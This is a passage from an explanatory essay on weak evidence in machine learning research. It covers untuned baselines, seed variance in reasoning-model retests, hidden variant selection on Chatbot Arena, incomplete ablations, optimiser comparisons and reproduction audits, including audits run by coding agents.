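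Few authors reported enough for readers to do such a calculation. Card and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from the 2018 meeting of EMNLP, a language processing conference, and found that 74 per cent reported the best hyperparameters, but only 10 per cent gave the number of trials and 8 per cent the range searched. They estimated that one widely used question-answering model needed 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, before its expected best score matched the published one. The original authors may have reached that score faster through experience, but their paper didn't mention the experience or the search.

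Giving each method the same number of trials does not guarantee a fair comparison. Card and colleagues point out that methods have different hyperparameters, and that researchers already know roughly which settings suit a popular method. They therefore ask researchers to report their tuning budgets but do not prescribe one. A comparison with unequal budgets can still be informative when the method with the smaller budget wins, because tuning it further would not overturn the result.

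Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, modelled the whole benchmarking process and found that tuning, seeds and the division of data into training and test sets each markedly affect results. Ideally a researcher would repeat everything, including the hyperparameter search, for each measurement, but that usually takes too much computing. They found that an imperfect procedure using 51 times less computing came closer to the ideal when it varied more of these sources at once. The reason is similar to the one for the 30-question test. If the student changes only the seed, every run shares the luck of her one division of the data, and averaging can't remove it.

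### Weak baselines

A baseline can be weak even after long tuning, because the researcher chose a poor implementation or the wrong competitor. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of one algorithm on the same simulated robot with the same network size, and the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who happened to use the third would have an easy baseline to beat. A single setting could weaken a baseline as much. Another algorithm scored 2,790 on a hopping task with a small network and 61 with a larger one, with the other settings left at their defaults.

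Readers cannot detect this problem from error bars. The score of 61 had a standard error of only 33, so more runs would only have confirmed that this configuration performed badly. To detect it, a reader has to know what the method can achieve elsewhere, as McGreivy and Hakim did when they reran fluid simulations with better numerical solvers.

Card and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a comparison of four models on SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated how many random hyperparameter trials each model needed for its expected score to match the published one. The proposed model needed 20 and the simplest baseline needed two, which suggests that the researchers who proposed the model had tuned the baseline much less. With many trials, all the models improved substantially on their published scores, and their ranking changed with the number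 of trials. Card and colleagues had to guess the original search ranges, so these counts are rough.

### Reasoning models retested in 2025

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer. After DeepSeek released one in January 2025, many groups trained small versions further with reinforcement learning and reported large gains in mathematics. They often measured these gains on AIME'24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition, which has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points.

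*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the original papers had averaged 64 attempts at each question to get these scores, while others had used a single attempt. The seeds here affect how a finished model picks its words, so scores vary even without retraining. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds and nine models. The 15 is probably the gap between the lowest and highest scores, since independent answers to 30 questions cannot give a standard deviation above about 9 points. In the paper's main results on AIME'24, most standard deviations are between 3 and 7 points. Running one model on five different computing clusters changed its score by up to 8 points.

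The researchers then retested the published models with the same software, using settings tuned for each model and ten seeds for the smallest tests. The reported gains for the OpenRS family were 10 to 15 points over the DeepSeek model it was built from. In the retest, the DeepSeek model scored 28.7 on AIME'24 over ten seeds, and the three OpenRS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7, also over ten seeds each. The largest of these differences is about 0.9 standard errors. DeepScaleR, which was built from the same DeepSeek model, scored 37.0, a gain of about 3.2 standard errors.

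Comparing the gains on AIME'24 with those on AIME'25 shows which carried over to new questions. Each gain below is a model's average score minus that of its starting point, using the averages Hochlehnert and colleagues report.

| Model | Further training | Gain on AIME'24 (points) | Gain on AIME'25 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 4.7 |
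| STILL-3 | reinforcement learning | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR | reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| OpenThinker | worked solutions from a larger model | 18.2 | 18.7 |

Seed variation is only part of the uncertainty in a result. For example, STILL-3's gain on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors when only seed variation is counted, which would usually pass as significant. Hochlehnert and colleagues nevertheless classed STILL-3 as showing no significant improvement, and its small gain on AIME'25 supports them. They interpret such patterns as overfitting, meaning that developers fitted their methods to the familiar test.

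Some of the reported progress held up in the retest. OpenThinker and other models trained on worked solutions improved consistently across tests. Reinforcement learning also produced real gains when researchers applied it to a raw model that had learned only to continue text, but how large those gains look depends on the baseline. On a 500-question mathematics test, Oat-Zero raised one raw model's score from 64.3 to 79.4, but the version that the model's original developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9.

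### Undisclosed variants on a leaderboard

Companies face the same temptation as the student when they choose which version of a model to enter in a public ranking. In Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses against the others. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64 per cent of the time.

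Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied data from 2 million votes and 243 models on Chatbot Arena. They found that companies could test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the score of the model they chose to release. From January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena with those of the companies they criticise.

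*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the confidence intervals overlap, since each extended about 20 points in either direction. But this does not answer the point about selection, because with that much noise, a company that entered 27 identical copies and kept the best score could expect it to be about 20 points too high.

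The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated the selection of variants and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the detailed account. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. In its own analysis, LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive.

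The two sides are describing different situations. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good models would start about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. Vote noise could not produce that much spread, so the variants would have to differ greatly in quality. Most of the gain would then come from picking a better model, which LMArena considers a proper use of testing, and new votes would confirm it.

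LMArena's reply leaves two problems unresolved. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to its initial response because companies could still withdraw losing variants without publishing their scores, so readers can't tell whether a company tried two models or 50. The variant that wins votes may also differ from the one people use. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled when Meta's Maverick model reached second place. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the public one, which may explain their confusion.

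Each extra variant also collects more of the Arena's requests, which a company can use for training. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of requests rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. As they increased the proportion of Arena data in a model's training mixture, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena pointed out that this test has 500 fixed questions and an automated judge, so the result may not apply to the Arena.

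LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated that September, explicitly allows all providers to test several variants. If a model was tested before release, LMArena labels its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for most of the luck in the original score. The policy does not require providers to disclose how many variants they tried, and LMArena shares the results for unreleased models only with their provider. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and set a public limit on variants, for example three at a time.

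### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

Outsiders don't know how many variants a company tried, so they can't simply correct its score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculated how many hidden attempts it would take for a published lead to stop being good evidence. If two models were equally good, a single attempt would produce a lead of at least 2.61 standard errors about 0.45 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one such lead is just under 5 per cent with 11 independent attempts and just over 5 per cent with 12. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a lead of 2.61 standard errors is therefore convincing only if the company tried no more than 11 variants.

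Variants of one model are rarely independent, because they tend to get the same questions right. The more alike they are, the less a company gains from trying another. Yang and Chen estimated that 27 variants could require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent variants, depending on how closely their scores correlate.

The right correlation is hard to identify, and an outsider can reach different verdicts from the same public data depending on how they calculate it. In one family of models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 between answers to individual questions pooled from two tests, but only 0.46 between overall scores. The overall score gave both tests equal weight, although one had 1,319 questions and the other 14,042. The shorter test therefore contributes about ten times as much variance, by the formula for standard error, and the models' answers agreed less on it. When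 Yang and Chen treated whole subjects, rather than single questions, as the random unit in the longer test, the correlation rose to 0.92.

They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on six fixed tests, and checked 394 leads of one model over the model ranked just below it. Even assuming no hidden attempts, only three leads were statistically convincing, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Moving up one place was therefore usually very weak evidence that a model was better than the one it passed. The ranking may still separate good models from bad ones, because neighbours in a list of almost 400 models are bound to have similar scores.

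The first-place model led by 2.61 standard errors. Whether that lead would hold up after correcting for 27 hidden attempts depends on the correlation between private variants, which nobody outside the company can measure. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on a later version of the leaderboard held up under every correction Yang and Chen show. They took the figure of 27 from the Meta case on the other leaderboard and do not claim that any company on this one tried that many. They suggest that leaderboard operators ask companies for the number of candidates and for a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores.

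### Why old test sets have held up better than expected

Selection can also happen across a whole field, when thousands of researchers tune their methods on the same public test data, but two studies found little evidence that this substantially inflates scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two heavily used image benchmarks, following the original procedures closely. Models were less accurate on the new images, but they kept almost the same order, and improvements on the old images carried over. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images and found little sign that repeated use had caused it. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one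 part of the test data and the organisers rank them on another. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Much of the difference comes from the size of the tests. ImageNet, one of the two image benchmarks, has 50,000 public test images. For a model with 75 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good models would score about 0.6 points above its true accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet has risen by tens of points over the years, so errors of that size barely change the overall ranking. On a 30-question test, if ten models each had a true accuracy of 50 per cent and their errors were independent, the best would score about 14 points too high. Similarity between models reduces the effect on both kinds of test.

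Also, these studies tested only whether a trained model's score holds up on new data, not whether a new method is better. If the student picks the best of ten training runs, that model may well be better than the other nine and score well on new images too. But the baseline might have produced an equally good model in ten runs, so this doesn't show that her method is better. A badly tuned baseline will also do badly on any new test set. New test data can therefore confirm both scores in her table even if her conclusion is wrong.

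## Incomplete ablations and overstated claims

A fair comparison can show that a new system beats an old one without revealing which part of the new system is responsible. To find out, researchers run ablations, removing one part at a time.

Suppose the student adds two parts to a standard image classifier. Part A is her new learning rule. Part B crops and recolours the training images at random, which makes it harder for the network to memorise them. In the table, "tuned" means tuned for that system.

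| System | Settings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | untuned | 70 |
| Standard classifier | tuned | 74 |
| With A | tuned | 75 |
| With A and B | tuned | 75 |
| With A, after removing B | still those tuned for A and B | 74 |

Tuning adds 4 points, A adds 1 and B adds nothing. But if her paper compares the untuned classifier with the tuned full system, readers will credit all 5 points to A and B.

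An ablation could then strengthen the false impression that B helps. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's numbers slightly at every step, discourages memorising, as B does. With B in place, the best settings use very little weight decay. If she removes B and leaves the settings alone, the network has too little protection against memorising and scores 74, so B seems to contribute a point. If she tunes again without B, stronger weight decay brings the score back to 75, because the drop came from using settings chosen to suit B.

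Ablations can also make useful parts look useless. If two parts both prevent memorising and either is enough, the score will fall only if a researcher removes both. If she removes them one at a time, she will conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of three parts takes eight versions of the system, and ten parts take 1,024. Tuning each of eight versions with 50 trials takes 400 runs, before she repeats any of them with new seeds. Researchers understandably test fewer versions and don't retune the settings, but readers need to know that they did this.

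### Recurrent language models in 2017

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) found in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* that tuning could explain a series of published improvements in language models, which predict the next word of a text. At the time, researchers mostly built these models from recurrent networks, and the usual baseline was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997. Researchers had reported better scores for two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and one known as NAS, which came from an automated search through thousands of candidates.

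Melis and his co-authors gave all three designs the same number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and had a program tune each one. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. The scores below are for Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. The earlier models had 24 to 28 million parameters, and the retuned ones had 24 million.

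| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three designs improved, but the LSTM improved enough to go from last to first. Retraining with different seeds typically changed perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues regarded a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead over NAS was probably not luck. Merity and colleagues, working in parallel, reached a perplexity of 57.3 with another LSTM.

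On a second collection of text, an LSTM with settings borrowed from Penn Treebank scored 76.3 (lower is better). Tuning the same design for the new text improved the score by over 10 points, to 65.9. The best LSTM and NAS differed by only 3.9 points on that text.

The result did not extend to a third dataset, on which models predict characters instead of words. The LSTM and the highway network scored the same there, and both were slightly worse than the highway network's published score. The researchers attributed the gap to having trained their models for about a tenth as long as the published one. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it heavily, which they called "nearly unavoidable during model development".

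Their own ablations show how much a part's value can depend on the rest of the system. When they removed variational dropout, which randomly switches off connections during training, perplexity rose by 1.6 in a small one-layer LSTM and by 6.2 in a larger four-layer one. Reporting only one of these figures would have misled readers about the effect in the other network.

The checks took a lot of compute. Tuning one model took about 1,500 trials. Melis and colleagues estimated that a simple grid search with five values for each of six settings would need nearly 8,000, but the correct number is 5⁶, or 15,625.

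### Faster optimisers for language models

Researchers still compare new methods with badly tuned baselines. A recent example comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. AdamW has been the standard optimiser for this stage, and researchers have proposed many replacements that they claimed were 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

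Many of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW without being any faster than a well-tuned version of it. Giving both optimisers the same settings does not make the comparison fair, because they may need different ones. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

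For the re-test, the researchers changed one setting at a time and kept a change if it lowered the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. They then estimated how much text AdamW would need to match each alternative's loss. If AdamW needed 1.3 times as much text, they counted the alternative as 1.3 times faster.

No alternative was more than 1.4 times faster than AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of numbers together instead of each number separately. They were about 1.3 times faster on models of up to about half a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. At that size, the advantage no longer led to better results on other tasks, with the AdamW model averaging 67.15 across ten benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately for their comparison,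 and their claim of a factor of 1.4 was among the closest to what the re-test found.

Tuning the baseline does not always make a comparison fair. The paper introducing Sophia, another optimiser, tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its software did not fully shuffle the training data, which lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With fully shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

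Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding that the gains shrink as models grow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they tuned each optimiser on a small model and used formulas to adjust the settings for larger ones. Muon, Soap and a third optimiser, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when the researchers left the settings unchanged. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its efficiency fell below 1.1 times AdamW's on the largest model.

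The earlier re-test may therefore have been unfair to Muon. Wen, Hall and their co-authors adjusted Muon's learning rate for larger models but not its weight decay, and at 1.2 billion parameters they checked their predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. Small errors in these settings matter because loss falls very slowly with extra computing. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2 per cent change in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent change in computing, so an optimiser that is 1.4 times as efficient lowers loss by only about 1.7 per cent. A slightly wrong setting can hide an improvement that small.

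Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, also found that how weight decay is handled matters. They replaced it with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. With this change, Muon was 20 to 30 per cent faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, while ordinary Muon was still only about 10 per cent faster. They devised the rule themselves, so it needs an independent test, like those of other people's optimisers in the first paper. None of these comparisons supports the original claims of a twofold gain, although Qiu's group expects larger batches to increase the gain it measured.

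The answer also depends on what researchers measure. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a study of small models, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons on equal data. But AdamW was ahead on language when the researchers measured training time, because their Muon software took up more than half of it, an overhead that better software can reduce. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Li, Gai and colleagues compared models after fine-tuning, a further stage of training for particular tasks. Once the models had seen enough pretraining data, those trained with AdamW did better. "Muon is faster than AdamW" is therefore an overclaim unless the author states the model size and defines "faster".

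### Four complaints about machine learning papers

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) described four habits that can lead readers to believe more than a paper has shown.

Lipton and Steinhardt complained that authors present speculation as explanation. In 2015, Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. They said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those signals as the network learns. They did not specify how to measure the shift, and later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong. Other researchers nevertheless repeated it as a well-known fact. Lipton and Steinhardt preferred the approach of the researchers who introduced dropout, who compared their method to sexual reproduction but kept the comparison in a section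 labelled "Motivation".

Another complaint was that authors propose several changes at once without adequate ablations. Such a paper appears to contain more work than a paper with one change, even though its authors have done too little. Lipton and Steinhardt suggested that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" If only one of three ideas works, a paper that identifies it is more useful than one that combines all three and reports the same gain, but reviewers may find the combined paper more inventive. Lipton and Steinhardt cited the 2017 language-model study as evidence but overstated it slightly, writing that standard LSTMs "topped the leaderboard" without mentioning the dataset on which the LSTMs did not.

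"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, uses the economist Paul Romer's term "mathiness" for mathematics that impresses readers without supporting a paper's claims. Its example is the paper that introduced Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, which included a theorem about convex problems, where any low point is also the lowest point overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem had little to do with Adam's main use. Its proof also turned out to be wrong. Adam still worked well in practice, which suggests that the theorem contributed little. Lipton recalled that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him to add more equations to a paper because reviewers tend to find them convincing.

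They also objected to misleading language, such as the phrase "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer" in a 2017 paper by Esteva and colleagues. The classifier did well on test images similar to those it had trained on, but dermatologists handle a much wider range of circumstances. Careful wording does not always prevent exaggeration by others. Kaiming He and colleagues limited a claim of human-level performance to the ImageNet benchmark, but popular articles continued to describe image classifiers as surpassing human abilities.

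Lipton and Steinhardt wrote the paper for a debate workshop and did not claim to give a balanced account. They took examples from their own work and from established researchers, partly to protect students who could not easily reply. They said that these habits do not make a paper bad, and that standards in some areas, such as reproducibility, had greatly improved. Their examples show that respected researchers have these habits, but hand-picked examples cannot show how common the habits are. They only "speculate" that the habits are on the rise, so their evidence does not establish the "trends" in their title.

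Similar complaints go back decades. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, Drew McDermott criticised artificial intelligence researchers in 1976 for giving programs suggestive names and failing to separate speculation from technical claims. In 1988, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe complained that researchers rarely evaluated how well their programs performed. Evaluation is clearly more common now, as all but five of the 200 papers that Hutchinson and colleagues examined evaluated a model.

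Lipton and Steinhardt suggested several causes for the habits. Authors with strong results may feel free to argue loosely. Reviewers may accept such papers because rejection does not guarantee that the authors will fix the flaws before submitting elsewhere. The field's rapid growth since about 2012 has left fewer experienced reviewers for each paper, and journalists and investors reward exciting claims. These suggestions are plausible, but Lipton and Steinhardt did not test them.

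### Whether faster progress excuses weaker evidence

Several readers of an early draft objected that a faster, messier literature might produce more progress. They compared research to stochastic gradient descent, a method for training neural networks that bases each adjustment on a small sample of the data. Each adjustment is less accurate but takes so little computation that training tends to finish sooner.

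In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published a network that was a breakthrough on ImageNet. They combined several techniques without ablations, and researchers later found that some of the techniques were unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted that waiting for ablations may not have been worthwhile, because the results were so important and the experiments so expensive.

This example does not justify accepting weak evidence for smaller gains. When a system is far better than its predecessors, people can use it immediately and work out later which parts matter, but a badly tuned baseline could explain all of a one-point lead. The comparison with gradient descent also fails. Errors from small random samples largely cancel out over many steps, whereas weak baselines and missing ablations usually favour the new method, so their errors do not cancel out over many papers.

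Lipton and Steinhardt replied that the field's loose habits were largely a result of its success, not the cause. Many of the papers that made deep learning work were careful experiments, for example on how to search for hyperparameters. They thought higher standards often require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. They would rather a researcher break their guidelines than withhold a good idea.

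A few days is an optimistic estimate for checking large models. Melis and colleagues needed thousands of training runs on small datasets, and warned that similar checks on machine translation would take substantially more computing. Other groups can do some of the checking later, as happened with the re-test of optimisers, but the delay can do harm. Wen and colleagues suspect that unfair comparisons have discouraged developers from adopting better optimisers. If so, exaggerated claims of a twofold speedup have delayed the use of optimisers that offer a smaller but real speedup.

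Neither side measured how fast research advances under different standards, so the general question remains open. However, some improvements take almost no effort. For example, an author can state in one sentence which parts she did not test separately, without running another experiment.

### When critics understate what systems can do

Critics can make the opposite mistake, which *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes as making the best current systems seem less capable than they are. For example, Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that automatically altering passages in a question-answering test could fool many leading systems, though not people. Researchers were still citing this result years later as a weakness of current systems. The best system that Jia and Liang studied scored 39 on one set of altered passages, but a system from 2019 scored 69.

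Some of this happens because careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a model from 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, and two years at another conference later that year. Newer models could give very different results. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the later model DeBERTa scored 96 per cent. Researchers could have analysed DeBERTa with much the same software.

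Some tests also contain only questions that a particular model has already got wrong. That model will score zero however capable it is, and similar models will probably do badly too. A low score on such a test is therefore poor evidence of a model's general ability, but Bowman found papers that cited these scores without explaining how researchers had chosen the questions.

Bowman worried that exaggerated criticism would weaken warnings about real harm. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe a researcher who says the system understands nothing, and may then ignore her when she correctly warns that it is biased. Underestimating current systems also makes it harder to prepare for more capable ones.

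Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He did not propose a matching rule for successes, because researchers tend to repeat successful results on newer models but not failures. His examples were selective and few, so they do not show how common underclaiming is. He also stressed that hype remained a serious problem.

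A claim about all current systems is an overclaim if it rests on an old system's failure. Bowman's rule is also useful for judging criticism of research habits. On its own, the 2017 study of LSTMs would be weak evidence about machine learning today, but recent re-tests of optimisers and reasoning models found similar problems.

### Limitations and the meaning of benchmark scores

Authors can describe a method's specific limitations only if they have looked for them. Hutchinson and colleagues recorded several checks that would help an author write a limitations section, though they did not study such sections themselves. In their sample, authors seldom analysed errors or gave examples of how a model behaved, and they rarely reported separate results for different groups or types of case. Most also relied heavily on measures that treat different kinds of mistake alike, such as accuracy, which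 in a medical test counts a missed tumour and a false alarm equally. An author who has only an overall accuracy score cannot say when or how her method might fail elsewhere.

Specific limitations help other researchers decide what to test. Wen, Hall and their co-authors noted that they had not tested models above 1.2 billion parameters, so another group knows to try larger ones. A general call for more research would have been less helpful.

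Even a precise score can mislead if the benchmark does not measure what it is supposed to, a problem psychologists call poor construct validity. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a 2016 study in which Chen, Bolton and Manning examined a reading comprehension benchmark based on news articles. A single sentence from the article was enough to answer 73 per cent of the questions, only 2 per cent required several sentences, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors. A high score was therefore little evidence that a model could follow a whole article.

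In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. They filtered 46,114 conference papers by keyword and with a language model, then had 29 experts review those that remained. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what was intended, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate because the coding involved judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

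The AIME mathematics competition illustrates the difference between precision and validity. Entrants may not use calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Running the model with more seeds would make the score more precise, but it would not make the score a better predictor of that ability.

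Claims based on safety benchmarks are especially easy to overstate because researchers often disagree about what terms such as "harmlessness" mean. A developer could accurately report a large, repeatable improvement on a harmlessness test and still overclaim by saying the model had become safer in general.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of imperfect benchmarks. It argues that researchers could estimate an ability such as mathematical reasoning by combining many tests, using formal models from psychology of how scores relate to ability. Simply averaging the scores will work only if the tests have different faults. If most of them contain problems the language model saw in training, those tests will overstate its ability, and so will the average.

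## What reproduction attempts and error audits have found

The re-tests of fluid solvers, optimisers and reasoning models each covered one area of machine learning, usually one where somebody already suspected a problem. Other researchers have tried to reproduce broader samples of papers. Their success rates range from about 8 to 86 per cent, largely because they tried different things and defined success differently.

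### Reproducing papers by hand

In 2019 Raff reported on 255 papers whose methods he had tried to write from scratch without the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5 per cent of them. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) that he did this over several years and chose papers relevant to his own software library. They think his figure is probably too high for machine learning as a whole, because the library leans towards statistical methods and each method he wrote made the next one easier.

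Their own study started from the ten most cited empirical papers in artificial intelligence from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because the experiments needed data or hardware they could not practically get. Seven of the remaining 22 came with both code and data, so the team ran that code and wrote whatever was missing. For the other 15 they had only the data and wrote the code themselves. They spent up to 40 hours of focused work on each paper and did not contact its authors, reasoning that the documentation should contain everything a reader needs.

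The team treated one method run on one dataset as one experiment, so the number of experiments in a paper ranged from 1 to 68. The team counted an experiment as a success if it gave the original numbers, or different numbers that led to the same conclusion. A paper was a success if every experiment the team completed had succeeded, and a partial success if some had succeeded and others had failed.

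| What the original authors had shared | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Successes and partial successes make up half of the 22 papers, or 37 per cent of the original 30. Where both code and data were available, the share is six out of seven papers, or 86 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 42 to nearly 100 per cent. If shared code made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the table would still appear about 6 per cent of the time. Researchers who share code may also be more careful in other ways. Shared code very probably helps, since it leaves less to guess, but the study is too small to show by how much.

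Under these rules, a paper can count as a success on very little evidence. The team completed every experiment for only three papers and ran out of time on 12. For a paper by Akay and Karaboga, they completed about eight of 68 experiments and only one agreed with the original, which makes the paper a partial success. For a paper by Saad, Bovik and Charrier, they completed one of ten experiments, and because it agreed, the paper counts towards the six full successes. The results table labels this paper a partial success, but the totals in the text add up only if it is a full one. Two of the failures are also hard to interpret, because the team got no result and could not tell whether the paper lacked detail or they lacked the expertise to follow it.

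Gundersen and colleagues also found that 12 of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously. In five cases the dataset available online did not match the one in the paper, and four papers did not describe how the data were divided into training and test sets. The team reproduced none of the nine papers with these data problems. They reproduced all four papers whose code left the random seeds unspecified, probably because a different seed changes the numbers more often than it changes the conclusion. Poorly documented code mattered less than poorly documented data, as long as readers could inspect the code.

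Running shared code without repairing it succeeds much less often. Three earlier studies cited by Gundersen and colleagues repeated 25, 26 and 32 per cent of their selected papers this way, though the 25 per cent figure comes from only eight papers on language processing. Belz and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that repeated experiments in language processing gave worse results than the originals more often than they gave better ones. Chance alone should make worse and better results about equally common, but if authors had picked their best runs, repeated experiments would tend to give worse results.

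### Agents that rerun conference papers

Forty hours per paper limits how many papers a small team can check. By 2026, researchers could hand much of the work to coding agents, language-model programs that write and run software with little supervision. Two projects used them that summer on papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). According to Kommersant's *Рекорды, робототехника и эффективность* (2026), the conference accepted 6,552 papers that year and featured 168 oral talks, which organisers reserve for the most highly rated work.

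SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, audited all 168 oral papers. Its agents downloaded each paper's code, models and data, set up the software, ran the experiments and compared the output with each claim. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40 per cent of a paper's claims in 34 cases, and more than 80 per cent in eight.

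Press accounts differ on how many papers these counts come from. 机器之心 gives 105, but 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives 92, the number of papers with at least five claims that SAI could check. The choice of total makes little difference to the percentages. Papers above the 40 per cent mark are 37 per cent of 92 or 32 per cent of 105, and papers above the 80 per cent mark are 9 or 8 per cent. 程's statement that 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced is a bigger problem. The 58 are all the papers except the 34 above the 40 per cent mark, so they can include papers for which the agents confirmed a third of the claims.

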